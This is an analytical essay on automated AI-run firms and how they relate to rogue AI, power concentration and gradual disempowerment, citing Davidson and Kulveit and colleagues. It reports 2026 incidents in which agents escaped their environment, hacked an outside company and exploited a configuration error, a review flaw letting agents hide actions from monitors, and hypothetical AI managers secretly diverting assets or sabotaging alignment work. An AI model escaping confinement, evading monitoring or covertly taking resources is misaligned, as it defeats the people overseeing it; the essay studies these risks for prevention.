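Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can respond to slow problems as they emerge. They would have time to understand the problem, so they could respond much more effectively later than today. They could also use advanced AI to help, if it wasn't badly misaligned. If the problem threatened everybody, everybody would have a strong reason to solve it. By the time an AI takeover is apparent, however, it may be too late to stop it, and powerful AI systems would resist any attempt. Davidson concludes that work on slow dangers can wait, while work on sudden ones is urgent. He is writing about gradual disempowerment, but the same reasoning applies to entrenched firms.

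An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on correction. Suppose automated firms have a 0.2 per cent chance each year of causing a global catastrophe. Over a century, the total risk is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

If people correct half of the cases in time, the yearly chance falls to 0.1 per cent and the total to about 10 per cent. If rogue AI poses a single 10 per cent risk, all within the next decade, the two dangers are about equally large over the century. But the chance that firms cause a catastrophe within that decade is only about 1 per cent, so someone with limited time and money should work on rogue AI first, as Davidson recommends. Without correction, the firms would be the greater danger over the century.

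The illustration assumes that people remain equally good at correcting firms for a hundred years. They might instead correct 90 per cent of cases in the first fifty years but only 10 per cent in the next fifty, because by then they depend on the firms. The total risk would still be about 10 per cent, but it would be only 1 per cent in the first half of the century and almost 9 per cent in the second. Correction would appear to work very well for the first fifty years, but people would need to preserve their ability to correct firms during that time, because restoring it afterwards would be much harder.

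Dependence could reduce that ability. A hospital that has run on one company's software for twenty years may have no staff who know how to work without it. Employees the firm no longer needs can't threaten to strike, and Davidson accepts that states will likewise have less reason to serve their citizens. A government may understand the problem and still find that every solution would close hospitals or cut off electricity.

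People may not come to understand the problem, either. To test his own view, Davidson makes the strongest case he can for a slow loss of control. In it, people increasingly choose AI products that play down the danger and treat warnings as attacks on their status. Those who want truthful AI become a shrinking minority. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, though he still considers a deliberate takeover, by AI systems or by people using them, a much bigger worry.

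Two environmental problems suggest that dependence matters more than speed. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and governments agreed two years later to limit the chemicals responsible. The layer is now slowly recovering. Climate change also developed slowly and gave plenty of warning, but emissions were still rising decades later. Manufacturers could replace the chemicals in fridges and spray cans fairly cheaply, while almost the whole economy ran on fossil fuels.

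Davidson's advice to wait is therefore sensible for some work, such as deciding exactly how to regulate an automated firm that may exist in 2060, but risky for preparations that have to be made early. For example, a hospital that wants to be able to leave its software supplier has to keep its records in a format other companies can read, and train some staff to work without the system, before it needs to leave.

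### How the two dangers combine

Companies build most of the AI systems that might go rogue, and competition affects how carefully they build them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the Ford Pinto. Ford was losing sales to foreign carmakers in the 1960s and planned to design and build the Pinto in 25 months. It delivered the car early, but with a serious safety problem involving the fuel tank. Hendrycks and colleagues also quote a Microsoft executive who wrote in an internal email about AI that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later.

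A company can neglect safety even if its managers have estimated the risk correctly. Suppose an extra month of testing would reduce the chance of a disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but would cost the company £500 million in lost sales. The disaster would cost the company all £10 billion it has and the world £1 trillion. The testing is therefore worth £10 billion to the world but only £100 million to the company. A company that cares only about its own money will skip the testing, and a company that does it will fall behind its competitors.

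An automated firm could also help a rogue AI after its release. Grace doubts that intelligence alone brings power, because an AI system may have no money, allies or legal rights, and its owners receive the proceeds of its work. An AI manager in an automated firm would have fewer of these problems, because it could use the company's bank accounts, sign contracts in its name, hire people and pay lawyers. Somebody might question an unknown customer who spent £10 million on computing power, but the same purchase would attract little attention if made by a company that already spends £1 billion a year on computing.

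The company would also help shield a rogue AI from investigation. Outsiders normally need evidence of wrongdoing before they can legally seize a company's computers or read its records, and its owners have little reason to investigate while profits are rising. But a company produces records that a hidden program doesn't, such as accounts and tax returns, so a good auditor might catch a rogue system that had otherwise gone unnoticed. If nobody caught it, the catastrophe could combine the two patterns in the table, with years of ordinary growth followed by a sudden seizure of control.

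### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again, this time for 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

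These incidents are good evidence that agents can get around the limits their developers set. They are weaker evidence that the agents have lasting aims of their own, since an agent may break out because that helps with its current task. But an agent can do damage without lasting aims. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

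The pauses show that a company can restrain itself, even when waiting is expensive and its rivals are still working. The time OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment also rose by 77 per cent from January to September, and it rose faster after the July incident.

But the pauses were narrow. The first lasted two weeks and covered one kind of training for OpenAI's latest models intended for release. In August, OpenAI imposed further restrictions on its Astra model because it might have had dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power that Astra-class models used in this kind of training fell by 59 per cent. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. The restrictions probably still reduced the danger, because they moved work to models that OpenAI considered less risky, but they did little to slow the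 company's research as a whole.

Outsiders also had limited ability to check whether it was safe to resume training. OpenAI tested its new defences by having agents try to break out, and fixed the flaws they found. It said they had found no route to the internet that an agent could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. But in a separate review earlier in the year, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its main safeguards. The two organisations had not verified this when training resumed on 1 October, or when they published their findings three weeks later.

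Competition also limits how much the public can learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, especially for anyone who wants AI progress to slow down, but the removal means people outside the company have to take much of METR's warning on trust.

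Some people inside these companies don't think voluntary restraint is enough. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI described in September how AI was speeding up its research, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at about the same time for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and for mandatory safety rules. He has good reason to want both, since a company that slows down alone may only lose its place to a less careful one.

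People noticed the 2026 incidents and decided to stop the training. OpenAI's September report emphasises that people still decide when to expand, pause or release its systems. A more automated developer would have fewer staff to notice a problem, and it might let software with the same faults as the system in question decide whether to pause.

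## Automated firms compared with power concentration and gradual disempowerment

An automated firm could leave most people powerless even if none of its software goes rogue. A few people might use the firm to control everyone else, which would be power concentration. Or people in general might slowly lose influence as companies and governments stop needing them, which would be gradual disempowerment.

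### Why institutions have served people

The fullest account of gradual disempowerment comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
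3. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one spreads to the others.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The second step is the most distinctive. A mining company that needs healthy miners has a reason to pay for a clinic even if its directors don't care about anyone's health. Wages have been about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work.

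States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wanted skilled workers and a willing army had a reason to build schools and extend the vote, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. Culture has also depended on people, though this restrained it less. An ideology could do terrible harm, but one that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems can spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could survive without healthy human followers.

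The share of income paid as wages changed little over a century of new machines, which could also count against the argument. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people did the rest, while AI might eventually do nearly everything.

Another reason for doubt is that rich countries already spend heavily on people whose work they don't need. Pensioners pay less tax than workers and don't fight in wars, yet governments rarely cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. But pensioners also have the support of workers, whom governments do need, because many workers have retired parents and most expect to grow old themselves. If AI replaced almost everyone, nobody would have that kind of support.

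### Where firms enter

Firms are involved from the start because they decide whether to employ people or buy software. Competition, tax and labour laws all push them towards software. Suppose a worker costs a company £40,000 a year, including £10,000 in tax and social security, and software could do the job for £35,000. The company saves £5,000 a year by switching, even though the worker would be cheaper without those charges. The state loses £10,000 a year unless it taxes the software too.

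Firms may also stop training people before software can replace them. A law firm that expects AI to draft its contracts in five years has little reason to train junior lawyers now, and students have little reason to choose law. If the software turns out worse than expected, the firm may have to use it anyway, because it no longer has enough experienced lawyers.

Companies can then use some of the money they save to lobby and advertise for more automation. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence laws and attitudes to smoking. They also note that most of the largest social media sites belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI. Friendlier laws and attitudes would let companies automate further and earn more, which would give them more to spend on influence.

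The state could respond by taxing the companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this would give the state more power over its citizens, because they would depend on it for their living just as it stopped needing their taxes.

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people get richer while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, the more severe outcome, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses can pay more for land and energy. Relative disempowerment would be hard to recognise because most of the usual economic statistics would be improving. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want new ones, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. These measurements would be a useful test of their argument, which rests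 on incentives and historical comparisons and gives no probability for either outcome.

### Taking power and being given it

Power concentration could happen suddenly, through a coup. Anyone trying to seize a country by force normally needs the cooperation of many people, who may refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

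AI could remove this obstacle in several ways. A head of government or of a company could replace staff with systems that obey only him. A developer could secretly train the systems it sells to the army to be loyal to the developer, and ordinary tests might not reveal this. Or a company could keep its best systems for itself and use them to plan and hack far better than anyone trying to stop it. An automated firm would be well suited to all three, because it would have few employees who might notice and object, and governments might already depend on its software. Such a coup could also turn into a rogue AI takeover, since the plotters would have to give their AI a great deal of power while removing the people who could restrain it.

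No coup has yet relied mainly on AI, so AI-enabled coups remain speculative. The slower route to power concentration has better precedents. Some oil-rich states neglect their citizens because oil revenue can fund the government, a pattern known as the resource curse. The intelligence curse is the idea that AI could have the same effect. If educating someone costs £100,000 and raises the tax they pay over a lifetime by £250,000, even a government interested only in money has a reason to pay for their schooling. If automation cuts the extra tax to £20,000, the government would lose money on schooling and no longer have that reason.

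The same reasoning applies to companies, which pay engineers well because they need them. It also implies that automated companies will have influence over governments. If three companies pay half of a country's taxes, ministers will listen to them more carefully than to voters who pay very little.

Outcomes in oil countries vary a lot, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocratic rulers. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. One explanation is that autocrats spend on welfare when they fear a revolt, as Oman's rulers had reason to. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, invested much of the money in a public fund. So the curse is avoidable, but the better outcomes depended on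 citizens who could threaten or vote out their rulers. Automated police and surveillance would make revolt harder, though elections would still work if governments continued to respect the results.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that companies like theirs could become too powerful. In a January essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei discussed authoritarian governments and then wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". In February, Fortune (2026) reported that he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with how power was concentrating, "almost overnight, almost by accident". In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of a world with too much concentration of power. One of his examples, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026), was "one lab ending up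 with too much power".

These statements are some evidence of the danger, because the speakers know the companies well and have a financial reason to play it down. But warnings are easy to make and can be a way to criticise a competitor. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* treats some of Altman's remarks about AI in the hands of a few powerful companies as a reference to Amodei. *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that Altman welcomes a federal framework for AI safety. Safety rules would help against accidents and rogue AI, but a company could follow all of them and still become too powerful.

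### Who receives the firms' income

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but he doesn't see why AI systems would end up with the money. Companies have human owners, who would receive all the income if AI systems earned nothing. If the systems did earn wages, competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them, since anyone with enough computing power can make more copies. The systems would then have nothing left to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax their wages at over 50 per cent and give the money to people.

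Davidson thinks the result would be a great concentration of wealth among humans. For example, suppose wages make up 60 per cent of a country's income and income from property makes up the other 40. The poorer half of the population earns 30 per cent of the wages and owns 2 per cent of the property, so its share of all income is

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 2 = 18.8 per cent.

If wages disappear and property ownership doesn't change, the poorer half gets 2 per cent of all income. If automation has also made the economy ten times as large, that 2 per cent is worth slightly more than their 18.8 per cent was before. They would be no worse off financially unless land and energy had become much more expensive, but companies would have little reason to make anything for them. The richer half would get the other 98 per cent, so humans as a whole would still get all the income.

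He makes similar points about culture and the state. AI may produce most films and news, but people with money will still choose what to consume, and others will copy those who are visibly doing well. A few dozen people control the leading countries and AI companies, which is few enough for them to reach an agreement. If their AI systems are truthful, they will get plenty of warning before they lose power.

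Davidson therefore sees gradual disempowerment mainly as a useful way of looking at power concentration and misalignment. He can imagine everyone losing power even if developers solve technical alignment, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He made this guess after a couple of days' work, in notes he calls very rough, so the ranking matters more than the exact ratio.

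He finds it more plausible that everyone would lose power if AI were moderately misaligned, meaning that it didn't seek power but didn't serve people very well either. But he doubts that moderate misalignment would last. Companies could set millions of fast AI researchers to work on alignment for years while people were slowly losing influence. Those systems would probably make progress if they were honest, and if they sabotaged the work they would be rogue AI.

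Davidson also argues that handing decisions to AI is not bad in itself, because well-aligned AI might be less selfish and more competent than politicians, and refusing to use it could be a serious mistake. This is a fair criticism of any measure that counts every decision made by AI as a loss, since a patient who lets a good surgeon decide how to operate loses nothing that matters to her. But she can choose another surgeon next time, whereas people may be unable to replace an AI system that runs most of the economy.

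### Owning a firm and controlling it

Kulveit and some co-authors replied in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, and part of their disagreement with Davidson is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks people could lose power even if AI does what its developers want and settles conflicts between their wishes tolerably well. He thinks people would be safe only if AI served the considered wishes of humanity as a whole. If AI were aligned even in the first, weaker sense, Davidson would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

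Kulveit also argues that people can receive income in name without having any say over it. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects money in the king's name even though the king now has hardly any influence over how much it takes or where the money goes.

A reader pointed out that English kings lost their power through conflict. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne after he too defied Parliament. On this reading, the history of the monarchy looks more like a violent AI takeover than gradual disempowerment. Shareholders are a better example for Kulveit because they lost control without any violence. By the 1930s, economists had noticed that professional managers controlled many large American companies, whose thousands of shareholders had very little influence. But those shareholders still received dividends, so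 the example supports Davidson on income and Kulveit on control.

Another reply is that people who live on dividends depend more on the state than people who earn wages. Davidson had objected that property and wages both need the state's protection already. But a worker who loses her savings can earn more, whereas one change in the law could leave someone who lives entirely on shares in automated firms with nothing, as losing a pension can do to a pensioner.

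When this discussion took place, most people in the United States and Canada also had no legal way to buy the most valuable shares, such as those in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Davidson answered that these restrictions would concentrate wealth among the people who are allowed to invest, and a reader added that they would limit most AI systems at least as much as humans. Both points are right, so restrictions on investment are better evidence for power concentration than for gradual disempowerment.

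Kulveit replies that he expects the AI systems of large institutions to serve the institution itself, and that the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it. This fits List and Pettit's view that a company can have aims that none of its members hold. A chief executive who decided that her company should stop growing might soon lose her job. If the company's software also learns to pursue growth, the company may keep growing even if nobody particularly wants it to.

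Davidson asks why the people in charge wouldn't notice this and change the software's goals. They probably would if they disliked the results and the company's board could rewrite the instructions in an afternoon. It is much less clear that they would if a change needed the consent of the board, several large investors and a software supplier, all of whom were making money.

One of Kulveit's co-authors added that people may give up power knowingly. A business owner might accept a deal in which he is rich for a hundred years and his AI then takes over the business and does as it likes. If enough owners accept such deals, others have to do the same to keep up. Davidson replied that this still involves misalignment, because the owner could instead hand over to an AI that represents his interests. The co-author answered that safe systems may perform much worse than unsafe ones, so companies may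 know how to build safe AI and still not use it. As with the careful companies in the production web, much depends on how large a competitive disadvantage safety is, and nobody knows that yet.

Davidson seems right that the original argument doesn't show how the richest owners would lose their power. Whether a few billionaires are still in control may matter little to someone who owns almost nothing. It matters more to anyone trying to prevent the outcome, because limiting billionaires' power is a different task from making sure that somebody is in charge at all.

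### An AI representative for everyone

If AI makes institutions too complicated and fast for people to deal with, each person could have their own AI system to do it for them. Davidson thinks that giving everyone an AI that actively represented their political interests could fix many oversight problems. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend developing AI delegates, but as one measure among many, and they don't think anyone has a plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

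The main difficulty is that companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and could afford better ones. Today a company's lawyers are human, so a clever individual with a good case may outwit them. With AI, the quality of each side's reasoning may depend on how much computing power it can buy. Suppose a company wrongly charges 100,000 customers £500 each, or £50 million in total. The company might reasonably spend £5 million defending itself, while a customer acting alone would sensibly spend perhaps £50, a hundred-thousandth as much.

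If all the customers joined together, they would also have £5 million. AI representatives might make this much easier, since they could find one another and agree terms in minutes. But the company's systems would share information and a goal from the start, while the customers would want different things. Some would accept a quick refund of £200, and others would insist on going to court.

How much this matters depends on how much extra computing power helps. If £50 buys legal advice nearly as good as £5 million buys, representatives could make the contest fairly equal. If the advantage keeps growing with the money spent, individuals could lose ground to companies even though each person was better informed than ever. They would still need courts and governments on their side, which a personal AI can't supply by itself.

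### Four imagined firms

Suppose four countries each have an automated firm that runs most of the electricity supply, hospitals and freight with hardly any staff. The firms are equally capable and equally hard to replace, and differ only in whom their software serves.

| Whom the software serves | Main danger | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The founder | Power concentration | Limits on what one person can order |
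| Dispersed shareholders who can't follow its decisions | Gradual disempowerment, with wealth concentrated among the shareholders | Advisers that owners can trust, and wider ownership |
| The AI managers themselves | Rogue AI | Containment, retraining or shutdown |
| The state that owns it | Power concentration or gradual disempowerment, depending on who controls the state | Elections, independent courts and a legal right to some of the income |

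The founder's firm is dangerous because its software does exactly what he tells it to. If he tells it to cut off electricity to a city that voted against him, no engineer is there to refuse. Work on making AI obedient would only give him more control. It would help more if the software refused illegal orders from anyone, if several people had to approve any change to its basic instructions, and if outside inspectors checked it for hidden loyalties. A court could also split up the firm, unless the founder had already become too powerful for courts to act against.

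In the firm with dispersed shareholders, a million people receive dividends without conspiring to do anything. They have told the software to make the firm as valuable as possible. It makes 40,000 decisions a day, which over ten years together cause most rural hospitals to close. Many shareholders, especially those in rural areas, would have objected if they had understood this was happening. Directors can't explain the decisions either, so supervision by shareholders, already weak in today's companies, has become a formality. If the shareholders had understood and approved, the problem would be their power over people who don't own shares.

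Independent AI advisers could show shareholders which decisions matter, so that they could vote on a few large questions. For people without shares, Davidson suggests in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the state could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. At a return of 4 per cent, £50,000 would pay £2,000 a year. People wouldn't depend on the government to renew the payment each year, although a later government could still take the money away. The scheme would spread the income but wouldn't help people understand what the firm is doing.

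In the firm whose AI managers have their own aims, share ownership may be a poor guide to who benefits. If the managers move 2 per cent of the owners' remaining assets into their own projects each year, and those projects grow as fast as the rest of the firm, they will hold half of the assets after about 34 years and 87 per cent after a century. Giving every citizen a share wouldn't help, because the managers would still be taking the assets behind it. If the managers stopped as soon as an auditor told them to, they would be misaligned but not rogue, and good accounting might be enough. If they hid the transfers, people would need to treat them like any other rogue AI. Davidson thinks that companies run entirely by AI should have a human owner unless there is strong evidence that the AI is deeply aligned. The owner would have the right to shut the firm down, but might not know that it was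 necessary.

State ownership prevents a private company from overpowering the government, but it puts economic and political power in the same hands. In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit describes two possible outcomes for government AI in general. If the systems serve the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever the systems propose, leaving no human with real power. If they serve the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both citizens and the rest of the government to fight that. Either could happen with a state-owned firm. A government takeover of the founder's firm would make people safer only if voters and courts could control the government, and it is best to secure that control before the takeover.

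A real firm could change from one kind to another. A founder might control a company for twenty years and leave it to hundreds of heirs who don't understand it. Its managers might then pursue their own aims, and the state might nationalise it after a scandal. The danger and the right remedy could change several times, even if the buildings and most of the software stayed the same.

### A separate danger or a meeting place

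The four firms suggest that automated firms are mostly a setting in which other dangers occur. If nobody outside a firm can correct it, the type of danger depends on who inside it can. If a few people can, they have a great deal of power over everyone else. If the firm's software could change course but resists anyone who tries to make it, the firm contains a rogue AI. If nobody is really in charge, because the owners can't follow what happens and the software carries on as instructed, people have lost control even though nobody took it from them. Adding a separate risk estimate for automated firms to those for rogue AI, power concentration and gradual disempowerment would therefore probably count much of the same danger twice.

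Some corporate harm involves no rogue AI, power concentration or gradual disempowerment. An automated firm could slowly poison its customers, as tobacco companies did, while its managers control its software and governments keep the power to stop it. By itself, this kind of harm is much less likely to be existential.

The best case for a separate existential danger comes from Kulveit's claim that institutions have interests of their own. If he is right, an automated company might keep pursuing growth even when no human benefits enough to defend it. Calling this misaligned AI would be a little odd, since the software would be doing exactly what the company built it to do. It would be a form of gradual disempowerment driven by an agent, the firm. Before this could happen, the company would have to become very hard for its board and owners to redirect, and boards can still replace both the managers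 and the software.

Thinking about automated firms is useful even if they are mainly where other dangers occur together, because a company, unlike "the economy", has a registered address, accounts and owners whom a court can summon. Long before anyone agrees on what to call the danger, regulators could ask any large automated firm who can change its software's goals, who would notice if the software ignored those goals, and who could run its services if it had to close. The answers would help show which of the dangers was closest.
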